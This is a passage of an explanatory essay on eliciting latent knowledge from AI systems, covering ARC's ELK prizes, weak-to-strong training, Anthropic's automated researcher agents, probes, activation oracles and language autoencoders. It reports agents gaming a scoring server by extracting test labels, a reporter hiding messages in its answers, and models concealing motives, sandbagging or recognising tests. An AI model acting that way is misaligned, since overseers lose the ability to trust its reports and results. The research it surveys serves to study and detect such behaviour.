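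That works if the best notes add to what people know and leave words like "diamond" and "robber" in place. In the worst case, the best notes might replace those concepts with a vast set of equations about atoms, or with something that people wouldn't recognise as a set of concepts at all. People could follow the equations to predict each pixel and still have no idea whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues call this an *ontology mismatch*, an ontology being the set of things that a description of the world refers to. They thought messy mismatches more likely than ones between neat levels of description, such as atoms and solid objects, because large networks already contain a lot of computation that nobody can interpret.

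### Penalties for the wrong reporter

A score based only on answers can't separate two reporters that give the same answers in training. A *regulariser* is an extra term in the training objective that penalises some other property of a network, such as its size. Penalising complexity or computing time might seem enough to favour the direct translator, because it needs only a kind of dictionary, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason.

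But the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Suppose simulating a person's conclusions takes 10^12 steps, and the predictor has 10^13 variables. If the direct translator has to read each variable once, it needs ten times as many steps, so a penalty on computing time will favour the human simulator.

In early 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that could survive every counterexample published so far. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", where *latent knowledge* is knowledge implicit in a trained model that we would like the model to report. A proposal could win without solving the problem, as long as ARC had to think of a new counterexample to defeat it. ARC suspected that better data would never be enough, and that a solution would have to depend on the network's internal structure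 as well as its answers.

According to its *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 of them prizes of up to $20,000 each. Including honourable mentions, the awards totalled $274,000. Most of the proposals explored ideas ARC had already considered.

The largest group of winners proposed rewarding the reporter for being useful to another AI. They would train this second AI to guess the predictor's internal numbers from the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter when the guesses are good. This is meant to favor the direct translator over the human simulator. Two worlds can produce identical videos even though the diamond is safe in one and has gone from behind a screen in the other. The direct translator's answers differ between these worlds, while the human simulator gives the same answers in both and so can't help the second AI tell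 them apart.

The reporter can earn this reward by sending hidden messages. If it can choose between "yes" and "that's right", each answer can carry one extra bit about the predictor's state. If there are 20 yes-or-no questions on which people have no opinion, it can use each of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations of answers as a code. ARC gave prizes to entries that restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent with each other. Even then, the reporter can give an account that fits the video and encode the message in details the video doesn't show, such as whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

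Sam Marks proposed a different regulariser, which penalises a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. For example, in a series of ten attempted thefts, the screen might take one second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt it takes about two milliseconds and falls between two frames of the video. The direct translator reports a theft all ten times. The human simulator reports nine thefts and then says that the diamond is safe, although the tenth attempt was almost the same as the ninth, so the regulariser penalises it.

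But a small change inside the predictor can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores facts as something like sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answer then has to change abruptly, and the penalty for abrupt changes may be larger for it than for the human simulator. ARC looked for a measure of smoothness that avoids this problem and didn't find one.

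Three of the winning entries instead proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and adjusting the reporter a little each time. For a very simple predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer, and after that it should be easier to update an honest reporter than to replace it with a human simulator. ARC notes that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. Its counterexample is a predictor that gradually adopts a second way of predicting. Even if the new method has only 1% of the influence at first, an honest reporter must learn to translate it from scratch, and a human simulator may be easier to add. The reporter could then be honest about facts stored in the old way but tell people what they would believe about the rest.

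These counterexamples are possible networks that nobody has actually found. They show that the proposals aren't guaranteed to work, but give little evidence about how often a real reporter would go wrong. When the 2021 report came out, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case was possible.

### Two doubts about the goal

One critic used mathematical logic to argue that even a guaranteed translator might not help. In logic, an interpretation assigns a meaning to each word, and the same sentences can be true under one interpretation and false under another. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in the standard logical language has an interpretation that makes them all true. So if people reward a translator whenever its answers agree with theirs, training can favor meanings that make people's answers true. The translator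 might match the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs, if that fits more of their answers.

The critic saw two ways to rule this out. People could require the reporter's answers to match what is really in the vault, but building a system that finds out the truth amounts to automating science. Or they could require the meanings to fit the way the predictor works, which amounts to automating *interpretability*, the study of what the parts of a network do. The critic preferred interpretability because a translator only has to report what the predictor in effect believes, including its mistakes. He proposed training the reporter on the judgements of interpretability experts, starting while the predictor was still simple and following each of its concepts from when it first appeared. His account of what is missing is fair and agrees with ARC's suspicion about data, but his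 proposal makes the reporter depend on interpretability research, which can't yet explain large networks.

A reviewer of Christiano's 2020 argument raised a different concern, that making an AI safe may always reduce its performance. An AI trained to maximise some measurable quantity can apply everything it knows directly to that goal. In debate, the AI has to work out what would convince a judge, and in amplification, what a person would conclude after long thought. This extra step reduces performance even if nothing goes wrong. The reviewer thought any method for unlocking inaccessible information would probably have a similar drawback or create a new way for the system to fail. If so, no reporter could meet ARC's standard, which allows only slightly more computation than ordinary training. The reviewer hoped instead for a period, long enough to build a defence, when safe systems were in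 use and dangerous ones were not.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

The simplest strategy, training on what people can judge, might work well enough in practice even if it doesn't meet ARC's strict standard. Researchers can't test it directly on questions that nobody can answer, so they use a small model to stand in for the human. The small model labels examples, often wrongly, and they train a larger model on those labels. If the larger model is then more accurate than the small one, researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalisation*.

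They measure it by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as

PGR = max{0, (P_student − P_weak) / (P_ceiling − P_weak)}.

P_weak is the teacher's accuracy, P_student is the large model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and P_ceiling is its accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 90%. A student that gets 75% right has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, for a PGR of 0.5. A student that reproduces its teacher's answers exactly, mistakes included, as a human simulator reproduces a human's, gets 60% and a PGR of 0.

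Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), used a GPT-2-level model to teach GPT-4. They reasoned that a strong model already has good internal representations of many tasks, so the teacher only has to draw them out. Simple training on the teacher's labels left the student far below its full ability. When they added a term to the training objective that encouraged the student to be confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The models are now old, but later work has kept the same set-up.

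### Nine automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an attempt by Wen, Qiu and colleagues to have AI agents improve on such methods. The teacher had half a billion weights and the student had 4 billion, and both came from the Qwen family of open models. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods, and the best method reached a PGR of 0.23 on held-out test data.

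Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem. Each had its own workspace and a vague suggestion of where to start, and they shared findings and code. They could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. After five days and a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, they had reached a PGR of 0.97. Agents that started without the suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and did worse, but they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers had.

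One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher's label as unreliable evidence and combines it with the student's own first impression. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, and the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on pairs like this, Bayes' theorem gives

P(A is better) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%,

so the corrected label still favours A. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the figure falls to 31% and the teacher's choice stands. The method estimates the teacher's reliability from features such as how confident the teacher is and whether the student's impression stays the same when the question is worded differently. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, trains the student to be confident and consistent, so that if it gives A a 70% chance of beating B, it gives B a 30% chance when the replies appear in the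 opposite order.

The results transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline for coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. It depends heavily on the student's predictions before training, which are much less accurate for code. The team adjusted settings for the new tasks but left the methods unchanged.

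The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it was the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. So the method with a PGR of 0.97 may never have been tried at that scale. The researchers think they didn't get a clear enough first impression from the larger model because they asked it only for a one-token choice between A and B.

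Some of the agents looked for ways around the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge. Agents also worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the PGR went up. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks.

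Even the legitimate methods were found with the help of correct labels. They train the student without these labels, but the agents chose among hundreds of hours of experiments by looking at scores computed from them. Anthropic hopes that a method found this way will work on vaguer tasks, such as judging whether a research plan is sound, where nobody can compute such a score. In follow-up work, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had found methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, but each improvement was still measured by an objective benchmark.

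### Doing without a teacher

If a weak teacher's labels are full of mistakes, it may be better to have none. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, let a model label its own training examples by looking for a set of labels that fit together. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation* or ICM, gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D), where P(D) = Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labels).

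P(D) is high if the model can predict the label y_i of each example x_i from the other labeled examples. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labeled "true". The constant α sets the balance between the two.

For example, suppose four solutions form two contradictory pairs. If the labels follow mathematical correctness, the model might give each one a 90% chance given the other three, so P(D) = 4 ln 0.9 = −0.42. If the labels are scrambled, each might get 50%, for a total of −2.77. Labeling all four solutions true makes the labels very easy to predict, perhaps 99% each, for a total of −0.04. But this creates two contradictions, which lower the score to −2.04 when α = 1, so the correct labels score highest.

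A real set of examples has too many possible labellings to try them all. ICM starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly labels one more example, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the score improves. It sometimes accepts a worse score early on, which helps it escape a bad start.

On school mathematics and common misconceptions, models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct labels. When judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, they did better than models trained on labels from paid workers. Another task was to say which of two blog posts a man had written. People got 60% right and ICM got 80%, the same as with correct labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, doing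 better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

*Coherence* here means the probability a model assigns to a set of answers taken together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why optimizing for coherence helps. A set of answers with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to describe, so the most coherent set has the shortest description. When only a few examples have reliable labels, many rules fit them equally well, and preferring short descriptions is a sensible way to choose among them. The argument covers both debate and ICM. The quality of the choice depends on how closely the pretrained model matches the process that produced the data.

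ICM fails when the concept people want isn't salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems, where they counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one. The model had no way to discover this rule and did no better than guessing. Anthropic adds that the method can't handle long inputs, because the model has to read many labelled examples at once. That would make it hard to use with an agent that reads long packet logs.

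A wrong concept that is very natural to the model is more worrying. Suppose that each label based on what most people believe can be predicted from the others with 95% probability, which is higher than for labels based on the truth. The popular-belief labels contain no contradictions and score 4 ln 0.95 = −0.21, which beats −0.42. ICM would then choose them, and the result would again be a human simulator, even though no human had labelled any examples.

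### The critics' tests

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), asked how much of ICM's success came from easy tasks. They showed a model a few examples with random labels, then had it label new ones. This alone recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between no examples and many correctly labeled ones. Random labels can't teach a model what a correct solution is, so it must already have had the concept, and the examples only showed it which task to do. A method that needs little compute, which fed the model its own earlier labels and removed contradictions, recovered 83% to 100% of the gap.

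When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about another 10 percentage points, while the unsupervised methods they tested mostly gained nothing. They think the larger training runs teach the model new things, which no method that only draws out existing knowledge can do. They didn't test ICM with the larger training set.

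They also found that one of the original tests, a set of questions about misconceptions, leaked its answers because the rule against contradictions grouped together all claims with the same correct label. For example, one question asked for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the claims naming London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg were all in one group. A model that knew London was wrong could then mark the other three wrong without knowing anything about them.

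On the helpfulness task, the accuracy of the published ICM program's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Without the correct answers, nobody would have known to stop the program at the peak.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built harder tests. They compared methods that use no labels with methods that train on easy labelled examples, here statements about which of two numbers is larger. In one test, they took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a note to a randomly chosen solution in each pair, saying that a character agreed with it. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation or changing the tense lowered accuracy much less, presumably because agreement stands out more to the model.

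They also used political statements, each labeled for accuracy and for whether it leaned left or right. When they asked for accuracy, almost every method still sorted the statements mainly by political leaning. Someone who had only the output would have seen two neatly divided groups and no sign that the division was the wrong one.

The test closest to the engineer's problem used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they would be on most networks, no unsupervised method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. Training on the number statements gave 87% with a model of 70 billion weights, but only 67% with one of 8 billion.

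In a final test, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, but every method tested was about as confident about both. Combining many predictors, or adding easy labelled examples to the unsupervised methods, helped in some tests but not reliably in others. The experiments didn't include fine-tuning, and some of the mixtures were artificial, so better methods may exist. But the difficulties in these tests are ordinary ones that any overseer working without labels should expect.

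### Where there is no answer key

Nearly all of these tests have correct answers because some person worked them out. A well-informed person's opinion therefore matches the truth on them, and a student that learned to imitate such a person would have a PGR of 1. ARC met this problem in prize entries that trained a reporter on the judgements of increasingly careful people, in the hope that it would extrapolate from them to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to imitate a judge slightly more careful than any in its training, and miss whatever that judge would miss. The blog posts are a partial exception, since the correct answers came from the writers and the people who guessed were often wrong. Results that arrive later, such as laboratory measurements, could supply more tests of this kind.

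A small model is also a poor stand-in for a human teacher. A student that has seen little of a half-billion-weight model's output may find the truth easier to predict than that model's mistakes. But language models train on text that contains many human mistakes, so a capable model can probably predict those well. Training is therefore more likely to produce a human simulator when the teacher is a person, and good results with small-model teachers may overstate how often it will produce an honest student.

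Experimenters can reduce these differences by choosing questions that mislead the labellers and keeping the answers to themselves, as Canavan and colleagues did. But the method still has to transfer to each new use. Anthropic needed the answers to the coding problems to see that its best method had dropped from 0.97 to 0.47 on coding. If the engineer used the same method to label uploads that nobody could classify, it would produce a complete set of labels whether it had recovered all of the gap or none of it.

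## Can the overseer read the agent's internals?

The agent is a file of numbers on the company's own computers, so the engineer can record not just its answers but every intermediate result it computes while processing an upload. If the packet rhythm affects the decision, some of those intermediate results must differ between uploads with the rhythm and uploads without it.

In his 2016 post on informed oversight, Christiano pointed out that records of an agent's internals are hard for an overseer to interpret because training shapes the agent's representations for the agent's own use. The later parts of the network learn alongside the earlier parts and adapt to whatever representations they produce, but nothing in training makes those representations readable to an outsider. Even a very capable overseer may therefore have trouble reading them.

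As Christiano told Wei Dai, the overseer needs only the facts that the model in effect knows, so it doesn't have to decipher all of the model's internals. For example, the engineer needs to learn that the odd rhythm tends to accompany theft, but can ignore how the network converts time zones.

### Fitting a probe

*Activations* are the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. A language model produces a list of them for every token at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, each list has 4,096 entries. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum that turns one list into a score for a single question, such as "Is this upload a theft?"

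Suppose the list has only two entries. The engineer takes four past uploads whose true nature the company later discovered, and records the agent's activations for each.

| Upload | Activations | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | (5, 2) | 18 |
| Theft | (3, 4) | 22 |
| Backup | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Backup | (3, −2) | −2 |

The activations average (4, 3) for thefts and (2, −1) for backups. Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, 4), the direction from backups to thefts, so the score for activations (a, b) is 2a + 4b. Thefts score 20 on average and backups score 0, so a sensible cut-off is 10. A new upload with activations (2, 3) scores 16, so the probe classifies it as a theft.

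A probe takes little compute to run and is too simple to do much reasoning. If its weighted sum separates thefts from backups, the network has already computed most of the distinction. But the probe needs labels, and people can label only the cases they can check. In those cases, "this is a theft" and "an engineer would call this a theft" may fit the labels equally well. This is the same problem as telling the direct translator from the human simulator.

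### Models with a quirk

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes still find the right answer when a model gives a wrong one. They trained 96 models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, the models learned to accept totals whose first digit was one too high, such as 34 + 25 = 69, when the name was Bob. The researchers knew the right answers because they had built the questions.

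The researchers fitted probes only on easy questions with Alice's name, then applied them to hard questions with Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the right answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe could have learned to track either. Each probe's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A probe fitted to Bob's mistakes averaged 0.53, barely better than guessing, and one fitted to correct labels in Alice's prompts averaged 0.87. The best probe that had never seen Bob's name reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the difference between those two scores. When the name changed but the questions were no harder, the best method recovered 89%.

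Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Wording also affected the results, at least for methods that learn without labels. In one model, two such methods recovered 59% and 67% of the difference when all the questions had the same format, and almost none of it when the format varied. Most of the methods that used labels still worked well with varied formats.

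These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The models had learned the facts in pretraining, and were then taught Bob's mistakes through a light adjustment of their weights. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, the best method's share fell from 76% to 69%. People also know the answers to all these questions, so a probe that tracked what a well-informed person would say could have scored just as well.

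*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on deception that was less like their training examples. The researchers fitted the probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest behaviour by a Llama model with 70 billion weights, then applied them where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Even so, if one response in 10,000 is deceptive, an overseer would get about a hundred false alarms for every real one. The overseer would also have no reason to expect a deception probe to flag the network-defence agent, which isn't trying to deceive anyone.

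Probes may carry over less well to an unrelated subject. When Canavan and colleagues moved probes from statements about numbers to malicious computer commands, the probes did much worse on a small model than on a large one.

### Asking about activations in words

A probe tests for one property, which somebody has to choose beforehand. An engineer who has never thought about packet timing won't fit a probe for it. Researchers have therefore trained language models to take in another model's activations and answer open-ended questions about them in ordinary language.

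Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made such a reader by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The question to the copy contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the original model's activations at those positions, near the start of the copy's computation:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Here h is the copy's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation from the original model, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula scales v to the same length as h, so activations from different layers enter the copy at comparable strength. The copy trained on about a million examples, which included questions about instructions the original model had received, yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement was true, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded passage. The right answers always came from the text. Training took only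 10 processor-hours for a model with 8 billion weights.

A harder test uses facts that appear nowhere in the text. Karvonen and colleagues ran this test on models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). One kind of model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction without revealing it, and a third answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. Because the secrets were planted, Karvonen and colleagues could check every guess.

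The oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals. On the encoded instructions it scored 59%, against 52%. In a separate test, models learned facts about 100 invented people. The oracle was given only the activations for a sentence containing a person's name. It correctly answered questions such as what the person's favourite food was about 14% of the time on the open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained copy of an open model scored about 5%. The oracle also gave many wrong answers, because it had never learned to express uncertainty.

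Simple prompting tricks often worked better than reading activations. Cywiński and colleagues began the model's reply with the words "My secret is:" and let it continue, or had it write the user's next message. A weaker model given the resulting text identified the encoded instruction or the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Reading activations helped less, partly because a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so its activations may not contain the secret. In an early version of the experiment, reading activations looked much too easy because the secret-word models had trained on little besides the secret-word task, which left strong traces in their activations. The researchers corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat.

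All these secrets are easy to put into words, and the models had merely learned not to. The network-defence agent, by contrast, may never have learned to express what it knows.

### Limiting what the reader sees

An oracle's answer comes with no explanation of how it was produced. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes the answers easier to check by splitting the reader into an *encoder* and a *decoder*. The encoder compares the activations with 32,768 learned concepts and, for each token, passes on only the 16 strongest matches. The decoder, a language model, uses these concepts to answer the question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor its selection to a particular answer. The two parts were first trained together to predict how web texts continue, which requires no labels.

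In one test, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for prime numbers too far down the list for it to know, from the 9,950th to the 9,999th. They included the answer in the question as a "top-secret shortcut", so a correct reply had to come from the shortcut. When they asked the model how it had found the number, it tended to invent a clever calculation, while the decoder often revealed the shortcut. But the decoder did best without its 16-concept limit, and removing that limit also removed the list of concepts that people could have inspected.

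With the limit in place, people can compare an answer with the concepts behind it. For example, Llama often gives 9.11 as larger than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time when asked what else the model was considering. Date-related concepts were among the strongest in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects this error, which independently supports the decoder's answer.

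Huang and colleagues had no such evidence when they asked why the model refuses harmful requests. The model's usual answer was the user's safety, but the decoder's answer was legal liability about half the time. A law-related concept was active in 48 of 50 refusals, but that doesn't show that it caused them.

### Text that has to rebuild the activation

Oracles learn from questions that people can already answer. *Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, do without the answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first, the *verbaliser*, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average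 of

‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus this error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description has to carry information for this to work, but the two copies could in principle pass it in a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

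Descriptions of a model's activations can suggest explanations that nobody had thought to check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before anything in the message could have suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

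Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions suggested Claude had recognised a test on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether this measure changed as expected. It rose when they pushed the activations towards a pattern associated with testing, and it stayed level or fell when they made the tests more realistic. This supports using the measure for comparisons, but doesn't establish that 26% is the true rate.

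In one auditing exercise, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the models that score its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. They therefore knew the motive behind dozens of such habits, which an AI auditor had to find without access to the training data. Using an autoencoder greatly improved the auditor's success rate, but only to 12–15%, from less than 3% with other tools.

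### Knowledge the model cannot report

The closest test of the knowledge gap is Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They chose three kinds of fact that help a model predict text but that it can't reliably state: the age group of a blog's author, the period a book dates from, and the native language of a student writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for each fact in 32 wordings. With almost every wording, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text.

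This is good evidence that a reader can recover implicit knowledge. The network contained the information but used it poorly when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 got much better results than Qwen from the text alone, so an overseer could have used a stronger model instead. An overseer doesn't have that option when the agent is the strongest model available.

Finding out why a model acted as it did was harder. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 questions with the right answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen chose a wrong answer, they removed the misleading mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the error. Early in training, the descriptions became better at revealing this, but neither further training nor changes to the method improved them more. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

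After the first 100 of 500 training rounds, some descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the methods Qwen used in mathematics, although the reconstructions kept improving. A description can help reconstruct an activation by repeating nearby text, which gives an overseer no new information.

### The agent's knowledge or the reader's guess?

When a language model is used to read activations, its answers may come from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) checked this on a common test, in which the reader receives activations from a text that mentions, say, a country, and has to name the currency. The researchers also gave the text to an ordinary copy of the model, without the activations. With Llama, both scored 64% on average. With Ministral,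 another open model, the ordinary copy scored 68% and the reader 61%.

A reader could get such scores by reconstructing the original text from the activations and then answering from its own memory. When Li and colleagues made sure the reader knew things that the other model didn't, it often reported its own knowledge as the other model's. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), which also tries to improve these readers, gives this reconstruction as one reason they are hard to evaluate. The invented people avoid the problem because their favourite foods are in neither the sentence nor the oracle's memory. The 14% score on questions about them is therefore better evidence of reading than the 64% average on the common test.

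A reader from a different model family worked badly when Li and colleagues tested one. They trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, and it scored 0% to 20% on six kinds of question, while a reader made from Llama scored 41% to 84%. So an overseer may have to build its reader from a copy of the agent and accept that the two could share blind spots. *Split Personality Training* goes further by putting the reporter inside the model, where it has direct access to the model's internal states.

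Tools that read an agent's activations can also miss concepts that are present in them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes a concept's presence in the activations from an oracle's ability to report it. So if an oracle doesn't mention the packet rhythm, the engineer can't conclude that the agent ignores it.

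Autoencoders often get details wrong. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's reasoning is correct.

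Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that as the usual training continues, descriptions of a model's activations become more useful for predicting its behaviour but also include more unsupported details. They kept the gains and slowed the growth of unsupported details by having descriptions distinguish between ranges of possible activations instead of recovering a single one. Bazzani and Mossing used a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. This worked as a short final stage, but when they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

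*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that accurately reconstructing an activation from a description doesn't show that the description is faithful. For example, an activation might be described as "packets with an odd rhythm, which the agent treats as a sign of theft". If the first half is enough to reconstruct the activation, the second half could be false without making the reconstruction worse. A better test is to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

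Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6. They asked it for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, rebuilt the activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. But the behaviour was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce the original set-up through Claude's public interface.

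The engineer could do the same by changing "odd rhythm" to "normal rhythm" and checking whether the agent still blocks the upload. If it doesn't, the agent was probably relying on the rhythm. The engineer would still need records of past uploads to find out whether the rhythm is really a sign of theft.

Reading everything would also take a lot of work. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce 5 million tokens of description that someone or something would have to read.

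### Explanations that grow with the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has pursued a different plan, which is to search for an explanation of the network while it trains. Each time gradient descent changes the network slightly, a second procedure updates the explanation to match. If each update takes about as much compute as the training step it follows, explaining a larger network remains feasible.

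People wouldn't have to read these explanations. In ARC's sense, an explanation is a formal argument that lets a computer estimate how a network behaves, for example how often it will allow an upload, from the network's structure. The estimate starts from a *presumption of independence*, which treats two quantities as unrelated until an argument connects them. Say the agent allows an upload only if one internal signal marks the destination as normal and another marks the size as normal. If each signal is on for 90% of uploads, the presumption gives

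0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

for both together. If the agent actually allows 89%, something connects the signals. An explanation might point out that both respond to the nightly backup schedule, and the estimate would rise. The Alignment Research Center called making this presumption precise an open problem central to its work on latent knowledge.

Explanations of this kind could help an overseer notice when an output has an unusual cause. This approach is called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. In the SmartVault, the camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there, and an explanation found on trusted examples would depend on that connection. If a robber puts a picture in front of the camera, the diamond still appears on screen, but the usual explanation no longer accounts for it. The overseer can then reject the plan without knowing about the picture or translating any of the network's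 concepts. Similarly, an alarm system's silence would look suspicious if a change to the monitoring caused it.

Mallen and colleagues tested a much simpler detector on their quirky models. They recorded probe scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions, fitted a multidimensional bell curve to them, and measured how far each new case lay from its centre. They used no examples of Bob's behaviour to build the detector. With the best probes, Bob's hard questions lay further out than Alice's about 95% of the time. The detector may have reacted partly to the unfamiliar name, but it did worst on subjects where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that it also picked up the change in behaviour.

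But an unusual decision isn't necessarily harmful. New backup software could make an honest decision look anomalous, and an overseer who rejected every such decision would lose performance. The trusted examples are also a weak point, because if someone has already tampered with the monitoring in a few of them, the explanation may include tampering as a normal reason for the alarm to stay quiet.

ARC's approach also needs explanations to exist. Christiano had worried that some methods work without any argument for why they do. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman of ARC proposed a conjecture that would rule out one version of this. It concerns circuits that take in 3n bits and return 3n bits, with a different output for every input. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have about a 1 in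 2^n chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so about 2^n of them should do so, or about a thousand when n is 10.

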